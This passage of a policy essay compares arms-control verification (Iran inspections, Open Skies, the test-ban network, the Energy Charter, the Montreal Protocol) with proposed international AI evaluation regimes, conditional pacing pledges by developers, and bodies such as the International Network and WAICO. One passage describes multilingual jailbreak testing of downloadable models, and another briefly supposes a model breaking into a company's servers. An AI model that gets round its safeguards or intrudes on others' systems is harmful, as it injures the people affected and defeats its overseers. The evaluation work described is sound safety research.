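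On 4 February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad suspended the Protocol from the following day, according to *Ahmadinejad orders suspension of NPT Additional Protocol*. By November 2007 inspectors were relying on satellite images of a heavy-water plant they could no longer visit routinely, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) warned that the agency's knowledge of the current programme was "diminishing". Since early 2006 Iran had gone from feeding uranium gas into a single centrifuge to running 18 cascades of 164 machines each. The older safeguards agreement still covered those cascades, but it gave inspectors much less information about where the machines came from than the Protocol had.

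The agency could still reconstruct parts of the programme's history from papers and interviews, even as its knowledge of current activity declined. In spring 2006 Iran was refusing to hand over copies of two papers from its black-market suppliers, one of which described how to cast uranium metal into hemispheres. In autumn 2007, with the Protocol still suspended, Iran supplied both papers and let inspectors interview officials about work done in the 1980s and 1990s.

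The trial that began on 16 January 2016 had a firmer legal basis. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) classifies it as provisional application under the Protocol's own clause, and the earlier trial as voluntary. Under a deal reached in 2015, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran's parliament later passed a law to stop inspections beyond the safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA (2021), Iran told the agency about the law on 29 January 2021. On 15 February it gave formal written notice that the trial, which had run for five years, would end eight days later, on 23 February.

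Two days before the deadline, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, agreed a temporary arrangement with Iran. Surveillance equipment would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings. The IAEA reports that Grossi later told the Board this had helped to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what Iran made and where it went. But in remarks published by the Crisis Group, he said that repeatedly extending the arrangement made that record harder to restore. In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

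Later access cannot repair such a gap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors have recorded 5,000 centrifuge rotors and then see nothing for a year. When they return, Iran shows them 6,000. They can check every rotor and still not know whether Iran made 1,000 in their absence or made 3,000 and hid the other 2,000. Even if Iran cooperated fully from then on, they would learn only about new production. Documents might narrow the range, but the inspectors would have to trust documents written by the party they were checking.

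The binding safeguards agreement beneath the trial later failed too. Inspectors left Iran for their safety after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended all cooperation. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but as of November 2026 inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant that autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

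### Ten years of practice flights

The Open Skies Treaty of March 1992 allowed its members, mostly NATO countries and former members of the Warsaw Pact, to fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory at short notice. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 20 states, including every state due to accept eight or more flights a year. Russia and Belarus did not complete ratification until 2001, so the treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002.

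The signatories applied part of the treaty provisionally for an initial 12 months and then kept extending the period. That part covered the commission in which they worked out technical questions such as how to certify cameras and share costs. It did not oblige any state to accept a flight, so the trial flights were voluntary. States used them to test sensors, train crews and practise inspecting one another's aircraft. Canada had already made a practice flight over Hungary in a military transport plane in January 1990, before the treaty.

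This division of labour was sensible because the binding trial kept the rule-making body at work while states that were ready could begin flights with each other. When the duty to accept flights began, the crews and officials already knew how to carry them out. Members went on to fly more than 1,500 missions before the United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. The successful trial led to almost two decades of regular use, though it did not make the regime permanent.

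### A test ban still in preparation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has never entered into force. It requires ratification by all 44 states that took part in its final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so any one of them can keep it out of force for everyone. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023.

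The treaty has no clause on provisional application. Instead, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build a monitoring network that would be ready when the treaty entered into force. The Commission still runs the network, which now has about 300 certified facilities. They monitor the ground, the sea and the air for shock waves, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. Signatories can use the data whether or not they have ratified, which gives even a hesitant government a reason to keep the system going.

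Members still lack part of the regime, though. They can demand an on-site inspection only after the treaty enters into force, so if the instruments detect something that could be a small test or an earthquake, the Commission cannot send a team to look. The supply of data is also less secure than it would be under a binding duty. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sharing their data was voluntary. Some of the stations soon came back and began sending the missing readings, but other countries had been without them when they most wanted them.

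Russia's later conduct is more encouraging. When it revoked its ratification in 2023, it said it would remain a signatory and keep running its stations.

### The Energy Charter and the bill for Yukos

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, in December 1994 but never ratified it. Under Article 45, however, each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally as far as this was not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations.

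Ten years later, Russia pursued the oil company Yukos for enormous tax debts and auctioned off its main production business. Shareholders began arbitration in 2005, arguing that Russia had in effect seized their investment. They relied on the investor protections in a treaty that Russia's parliament had never approved.

The dispute over jurisdiction was largely about how to read the limiting words in Article 45. Russia argued that its law did not allow international arbitrators to decide this kind of dispute, so the arbitration clause had never applied to it. The shareholders replied that the words concerned only whether Russian law allowed provisional application at all, and that because it did, the whole treaty applied. The arbitrators accepted the shareholders' reading in 2009 and awarded them about $50 billion in July 2014. A Dutch court adopted a reading close to Russia's and annulled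 the award in 2016, but an appeal court reinstated it in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final challenge in October 2025.

Russia gave notice in August 2009 that it would not become a party, and its provisional application ended 60 days later, but the losses that the shareholders complained of had already occurred. The treaty also protects investments made while provisional application lasts for 20 years after a signatory leaves, which in Russia's case runs to October 2029. Neither the exception for domestic law nor the easy exit shielded Russia from the largest arbitration award anyone had won until then, though a government reading the clause in 1994 might have thought the two together meant it was accepting very little.

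### What kept a trial going

Whether these trials were legally binding had little to do with whether they lasted. Iran's second trial was binding, yet it ended on eight days' notice. States did not have to accept Open Skies flights before 2002, but by then the flights had continued for a decade. Russia's obligations under the Energy Charter were the most enforceable, but it left the treaty during the arbitration.

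What each participant received in return seems to matter more. A country that joined the practice flights could fly over others as well as be flown over, and a country that hosts test-ban stations can use everyone else's readings. Either would lose that benefit immediately if it stopped. Iran opened its sites without getting to inspect anyone else's, first in the hope of avoiding the Security Council and later in exchange for relief from sanctions. Once the Board reported it to the Council in 2006, and again after American sanctions returned in 2018, Iran had less to gain from continuing and could use the threat of stopping as leverage. The provisional trial lasted more than twice as long as the voluntary one, but Iran was also getting more in return, so the legal form may not be the reason.

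These four well-known cases suggest that a trial of AI evaluation would last longer if every participating government received test methods and results from the others. A government that only opened its developers to inspection would, like Iran, have a weaker incentive to continue. Four cases can't settle the matter, though, and arms control trials that failed quietly would be less well known.

### Where AI is different

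In Iran, nuclear inspectors lost a reliable count of physical items. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files. Someone with access can copy it while leaving the original in place, and can change its behaviour with further training after evaluators have tested it.

Shutting evaluators out also has different effects. Suppose Tarn expels the foreign institute for a year and then readmits it. The institute can test Tarn's current model from scratch, because measuring what a model can do today doesn't require last year's results. In that respect it is better off than the inspectors in Iran. But those tests can't show which other models Tarn trained in the meantime, or where copies of them went. Tamper-proof records of computing use might help. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes infrastructure among three approaches to checking AI commitments, but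 stresses that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

AI also leaves less time for practice. Tarn releases a new model every four months, so it would release 30 in the ten years that Open Skies took to enter into force. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. A treaty that fixed its test methods at signature would be obsolete before most parliaments had voted on it. The Open Skies arrangement might adapt better than the others here, because governments could provisionally apply the part that creates a body to update the methods, and let willing states start testing together without waiting for the rest.

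The hardest difference is that Article 25 binds states, but private companies hold the models. If a developer refused access that its government owed under a provisionally applied treaty, the government could not defend itself by saying that its law gave it no power to compel the developer. The government could pass a law granting that power before joining, but it would then lose much of the speed that makes a trial attractive. Or it could promise access only as far as its existing law allowed. Russia thought it had made roughly this kind of limited promise in the Energy Charter Treaty, but judges disagreed for years about what the wording meant.

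Developers would have their own interest in how the trial went. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition that would relax a limit on AI, whether or not meeting it makes anything safer. If the treaty protected trade secrets and let companies sue for leaks, developers could also bring claims against a government from the first day of the trial, and even after it withdrew.

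## Joining only if others join

Tarn's managers might think outside testing is worthwhile but refuse to let Tarn be the only company tested. A conditional commitment lets them agree to testing without taking that risk. The condition can be that a particular rival joins, that a certain number of other companies join, or that AI systems turn out to have certain capabilities.

### Three forms of condition

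A reciprocal commitment ("we will if you will") suits two parties that can watch each other, but it can deadlock. If each will admit evaluators only after the other has, both can keep their word forever without admitting anyone. To avoid this, one has to go first or both have to start on the same day. Each also has to know what the other is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards.

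A participation threshold sets how many parties, or which ones, must join before an agreement takes effect. Until then, signing commits a party to almost nothing. A threshold can break the deadlock in which each party waits for the others, because whoever collects the signatures can announce that enough parties have joined, and everyone's duties begin together.

A trigger depends on events rather than on what other parties do. Tarn might promise to stop training a model if a test shows that it could help an amateur build a biological weapon. People who disagree about the risks of AI can sign the same trigger, since a sceptic expects never to have to act on it. But nobody learns whether Tarn will keep the promise until Tarn has a lot to lose by keeping it, and by then Tarn has a strong interest in disputing the test result.

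A conditional commitment is close to a revocable one if only the party making it can measure whether the condition has been met. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

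### Five developers, three thresholds

Suppose there are five developers. Each developer that takes part in an evaluation regime loses 3 by doing so and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the five, including itself, perhaps because its evaluators publish what they learn. With n participants, each participant gets n − 3 and each outsider gets n.

Without a threshold, the five developers face the prisoner's dilemma again, and nobody joins. Whatever the others do, a developer gains 1 and gives up 3 by joining, so it ends up 2 worse off. Yet if all five joined, each would get 2 instead of 0.

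Now suppose the duties begin only when enough developers have signed, and end if membership falls below that number.

| Threshold | Who takes part | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
| Three | Three developers | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Four | Four developers | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Five | All five | 2 | – | 10 |
| Five, with one holdout | Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |

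At a threshold of four, a participant that leaves ends the agreement and loses its payoff of 1, so it stays. The fifth developer would see its payoff fall from 4 to 2 by joining, so it stays out. At a threshold of three, the participants only break even, while the two outsiders get 3 each. A low threshold therefore rewards staying out, but if too many developers wait for others to sign, the agreement never starts.

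A threshold of five removes this temptation, because there is no agreement to benefit from unless everyone joins. Five identical developers should all sign. But suppose one has unusually secret methods, so that taking part would cost it 6. It would get −1 by joining, so it refuses, and the other four each miss out on a gain of 2. The four could pay it to sign. Any payment above 1 would be enough, but they would gain 8 in total from the agreement, so the holdout could demand nearly that much. A developer whose real cost is 3 could also pretend that it was 6. At a threshold of four, the others could go ahead without the holdout and get 1 each. The test-ban treaty, with its 44 required ratifications, has the problems of a threshold of five on a larger scale.

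In the example, each participant adds the same benefit however many others join. That assumption is plausible when the benefit is shared knowledge about testing, but much less so when it is protection from a danger that any one careless developer could cause. If the regime protected anyone only when all five joined, four participants would each lose 3 and gain nothing. Requiring all five to join would then be the only sensible threshold, despite the holdouts.

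### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out would still benefit from a thicker ozone layer and could sell CFCs to anyone. The negotiators dealt with this by combining a threshold with restrictions on trade.

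The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, by parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The consumption requirement meant that a group of small users could not bring the treaty into force by themselves. It took effect on 1 January 1989. Within a year, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and they later banned imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a country that had not joined if they found that it was following the rules anyway.

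Similar measures would change the choices of the five developers. Suppose each participant refuses to deal with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 1 per participant and doesn't affect the participants' payoffs. With three participants, an outsider gets 3 − 3 = 0 but would get 1 by joining. With four, the last outsider gets 0 but would get 2 by joining. So once three developers have joined, the other two want to join as well.

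The trade measures would not get the agreement started by themselves, because the first developer to join would still get −2. A threshold of three solves that problem, since the agreement binds nobody until three have signed. A threshold of five would be too high, because the ban would begin only when there was nobody left to apply it to. The economist Scott Barrett made a similar argument about the Protocol in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and also stressed that members must find it worthwhile to carry out a threat to restrict trade.

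By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol. The trade measures were only part of the reason. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund that China and India had wanted before they joined helped pay these countries' costs. Industry also found substitutes for CFCs, so parties to the Protocol could do without imports from non-parties.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others to use trade in a similar way for AI. An international organisation would certify whether states meet shared standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market. Such a restriction would put pressure on a developer that relies on foreign customers, but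 much less on one with a large market at home. Members would also find it painful to restrict a developer whose models their own businesses wanted to keep using.

### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose duties would begin when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The developer would then have to let evaluators test the model and let auditors examine its information security and risk management. Government AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, would run some of the tests at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that development paused.

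The treaty would use an amount of computing power as the trigger for testing and a judgment of risk as the trigger for pausing. The institutes would control both, since they would set and revise the amount and judge the risk. Ideally the rules would also cover military models, and an international research laboratory would get no exemption. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective, so either could undermine it by refusing to join.

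The paper treats computing power as a necessary but imperfect measure. More of it tends to produce more capable models, but this is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, so the threshold that triggers the treaty's duties would have to change. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited in the paper, suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Earlier proposals for international agreements set the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the treaty leaves the number to the institutes. States can therefore agree on the treaty without agreeing on the number, but a state could then sign without knowing which of its models the duties would cover.

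The pause depends on tests that may not give a clear answer. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't show it is dangerous, since a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He therefore wants tests whose results would convince policymakers that a pause was justified. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, although they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

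The treaty's wording does not quite settle this dispute. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but requires a pause only if they determine that it does. If an institute finds nothing alarming but still isn't convinced, the first requirement is unmet, yet no pause is required. Given the state of testing, this could be the most common case. Requiring a pause whenever the institutes remained unconvinced would make the treaty far stricter and harder for states to sign.

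National loyalties further complicate the judgment. For security reasons, institutes may be able to run the deepest tests only on models developed in their own country, so each would have to accept the others' results. A government could then influence whether the trigger was met for its own companies. The paper suggests that an international body might carry out inspections, which would reduce suspicion between states.

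Other researchers think a treaty is unrealistic in the near term because states are rivals and ratification is slow. They prefer to build on voluntary standards and existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that governments and the public may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they recommend incident reporting partly to build support. The incidents of 2026 have made people more receptive to their proposal than could have been expected in 2025, but they haven't made the risk easier to measure.

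### The developers' own conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must introduce as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

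This differs from reciprocity because the condition depends on how far behind the rivals are, and a rival can't meet it by offering to pause as well. If two developers are level and both adopt this rule, neither has to pause, even if both would gladly pause together. The rule therefore requires restraint when it is easiest for a developer, but not in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

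In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter therefore asked for the means to slow development without promising to use them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies' reason was that none of them could risk slowing down alone.

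Amodei proposed a plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

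Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and asked governments to make other companies do the same. The later steps depend on others. For rivals to negotiate limits, the US government would have to exempt them from competition law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Infobae observed that admitting evaluators is the only step Anthropic offered to take alone, and that letting others watch doesn't slow anything down. That is fair, but Amodei argues that no agreement to slow down can work until others can verify it.

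Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's main rival thus matched its pledge within days, without a contract. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no matching pledge. The same month, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on every frontier laboratory to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

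### Protection against rivals, or a way never to be bound

All these conditions can be read charitably. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals that may be less careful, and the danger from those rivals remains. In the example of the five developers, taking part alone gives a payoff of −2, so even a sincere developer would attach a condition. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

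On a more suspicious reading of the same sentence, a company that offers to slow down only when doing so wouldn't put it at a disadvantage to its rivals gets credit for caution today and may never have to act. If every company waits for the others, or for governments that have shown little enthusiasm for a slowdown, none is ever bound. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A leading company also has a reason to favor a general slowdown, which would tend to preserve its lead.

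The wording of a conditional promise rarely settles whether the developer wants the condition to be met, but a condition that outsiders can check is a good sign. A developer that wants it met has good reason to specify which rivals must act, what they must do and by what date. Anthropic's condition about a significant lead is hard to check if the company decides what counts as significant.

A company that sincerely offers to join if others do would also try to get them to join, preferably through rules that would bind it too. Anthropic has a good case here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to have the power to block a model's training or release. OpenAI's proposal, published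 hours later, relies on agreement between laboratories and doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI did promise to publish its perplexity figures, which gives rivals something to respond to, even if they can't verify them.

Sacrifices made before rivals agree to anything are stronger evidence. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days. Amodei's essay containing that promise recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace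 the frontier*, called the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

For a developer that releases a model every four months, as Tarn does, a 14-day wait is about an eighth of the cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait would be half to three-quarters of it. The real slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model. On the charitable reading, we would expect a gap between what a company does alone and what it recommends for everyone. But a company that never intends to go further could also easily accept a 14-day wait. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. A dated promise to move to 60 days once named rivals did the same would be much more informative, because those rivals could then test it.

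The best evidence would come from a case in which the condition had been met. If OpenAI and Google accepted a common limit and Anthropic then found a new reason to wait, the suspicious reading would gain a lot of support. It would also gain support if a company loosened a condition just before it would have constrained the company. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy is awkward for Anthropic because it weakened the company's pledge to pause, and did so before rivals had agreed to anything. But Anthropic made the change openly, and a company that has decided it cannot keep a promise is right to say so before the promise comes due.

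In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country paused together. If Amodei would support such a pause, the real obstacle is what other countries do, and verification and reciprocity could remove it. If he wouldn't, no number of participants would be enough for a pause, although Anthropic might still accept a slower pace. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a condition that Anthropic itself would judge.

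## What powers states give to joint evaluation

Under the last of Amodei's conditions, Anthropic would decide for itself whether people can build AI safely. Governments that want someone else to decide, and want the decision recognized in more than one country, need a shared body. They already have a few, including the International Network and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model. The EU can act against models on its own market, but it does so under its own law.

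### From advice to a veto

Suppose a country called Tarn joins a body that several countries have set up to evaluate AI. The weakest power the members could give the body is to share testing methods, leaving each country to run its own tests. The body could also organise joint tests, in which several national institutes test the same model and compare results. With more power, it could access Tarn's models before release, publish its findings over Tarn's objections, or send inspectors into Tarn's data centres to look for undeclared models. The strongest power would be to delay or block a release.

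| Power | What the body could do to Tarn | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods | Send its government advice on testing | The International Network; WAICO, on paper; the US–China dialogue, if it develops as Bessent expects |
| Test together | Compare several countries' results on a model Tarn has released | The International Network |
| See unreleased models | Test a model before customers get it | National institutes, by agreement with developers |
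| Publish findings | Report a bad result that Tarn wants to keep quiet | The International Network, but only for tests its members choose to run |
| Inspect sites | Check Tarn's data centres against its declarations | Nobody for AI; the IAEA for nuclear material |
| Delay or block a release | Keep a model off the market | The EU, within its own market |

The order is only rough. A body that tests released models and publishes everything may worry Tarn more than one that sees unreleased models but must keep what it learns confidential. But the third power goes much further than the second, because anyone can test a model Tarn has released, while access to an unreleased one requires Tarn's permission, and its government may have its own reasons to forbid that access. So far, the bodies that states share have had no power beyond the second.

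### The International Network

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to create the International Network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Just before that meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body.

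The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a move towards rigorous and comparable measurement, and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. The new purpose is easier for governments to share, because two countries can agree on how often a model succeeds at a hacking task even if they disagree about how much hacking ability is acceptable. Adan and colleagues had already advised the network not to take up the question of what is acceptable, because it is a question about values.

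The members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked to answer from a given text. The exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results.

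The second exercise, led by Singapore's institute in early 2025, covered two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test whether the models would help with crimes, breach privacy or copyright, or give way to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers. The differences in safeguards matter because someone who wants harmful help can translate the request. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in English and 80% in another language, the 80% is a better measure of how well the safeguard would stop a determined user.

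A third exercise later in 2025 tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the exercise provides little evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so no developer had to give permission and no government had to admit foreign evaluators. The exercises therefore did not show whether the members could work together on a model that somebody wanted to keep secret.

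Small differences in method can produce very different scores for the same model. Suppose Tarn's new model has a 20% chance of completing any given hacking task on each try, and the tries are independent. One institute gives the model a single attempt at each task and records 20%. Another gives it ten attempts and counts a task as done if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the second institute records 89%. If their governments have agreed to act on any score above 50%, only the second government has to act, though both institutes tested the model honestly.

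The network's first guidance document, which its members completed around a 2026 meeting in Seoul, is largely about differences of this kind. According to AISI, it covers how to choose a test that fits the evaluation's purpose and how to keep model settings and scoring comparable. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. An institute that does this poorly will report that a model is weaker than it is. Singapore's institute has separately taken up how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model, since testing the model alone can miss what happens in use.

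The guidance is not binding, and the network has no power over its members or over developers, which limits the value of even a perfect test. In a piece on working with limited resources, the French institute advises evaluators to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The network makes no joint decision after a joint test, so ten members can read the same alarming result and each decide separately whether and how to respond.

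That is a weakness, but common methods would be useful to a stronger body later. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, for example, may require each country's institute to accept results from the others, and no government will agree to that if the results depend on who ran the test. The network also makes provisional participation easy, because a country can take part in one exercise, learn how the other members work, and skip the next.

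### The US–China dialogue

China belongs to none of this, although its developers are among the strongest outside the United States. The US and Chinese governments have been talking about AI separately since President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of that summit, but the United States had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. The analysis warned that the talks would be vulnerable to worries about intent, access, verification, security and relative advantage.

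By late September the United States had agreed, and the two countries announced a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* described the announcement as a sign that both were trying to contain their technological rivalry pragmatically.

The incident channel doesn't fit on the scale of evaluation powers, because a government uses it after something has gone wrong, but it could still lead to evaluation. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with several subgroups, introduced in phases. Technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists would take part. The proposal is based on an existing forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea, and one of the proposed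 tasks is to consult after an incident and review what happened. If an American model had broken into a Chinese company's servers, Chinese officials in such a review would presumably want to know what tests the developer had run beforehand and what the results were, so they would be asking for evaluation results, though for a model already in use.

In November, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange testing practices, which would put the dialogue at the bottom of the scale. Exchanging practices doesn't let either side see the other's models or even its results. To test together, the governments would have to agree on a model, a set of tests and a place to run them. They could copy the network's first exercises. Developers in both countries have released models that anyone can download, so each government could test one American and one Chinese model at home and then compare scores.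 This would show them whether they measure the same thing, without revealing secrets to either side.

A much stronger arrangement would conflict with American policy. The Trump administration opposes global rules for AI, and in September 2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of the technology. That position rules out a body that could delay an American release, and probably one with a right to inspect American data centres. It still allows shared methods and joint testing, because neither gives anyone authority over an American company.

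*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) supports "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic. Neither country has to trust the other before it starts, but, as in the repeated game, a country that can't see what its rival is doing can't respond when the rival stops. This weakness matters a great deal for safety work that slows a country down, and hardly at all for work that helps the country whatever its rival does.

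### The organisation in Shanghai

WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and voting rules, all of which the International Network lacks. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and the number of founding members later rose to 38. Most of the founding members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The 38 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the EU.

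The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) sets out the agreement's main terms. Any state may apply without meeting any criteria, and a Council of the members approves applications. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. A member can withdraw with at least a year's written notice, but still owes anything it already owed, such as unpaid contributions.

Two founding states had completed their approval by mid-November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and the Russian government then accepted it by decree, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). When the agreement takes effect is less certain. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November,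 but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and doesn't name a third country, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two dates.

A threshold of three gets the organisation started quickly but produces some odd results while it has few members. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With three members, any two can therefore outvote the third. If all 38 founding states ratify, the quorum will be 26, and 18 votes will be enough at a meeting of that size, so fewer than half of the members could pass a decision that the rest oppose.

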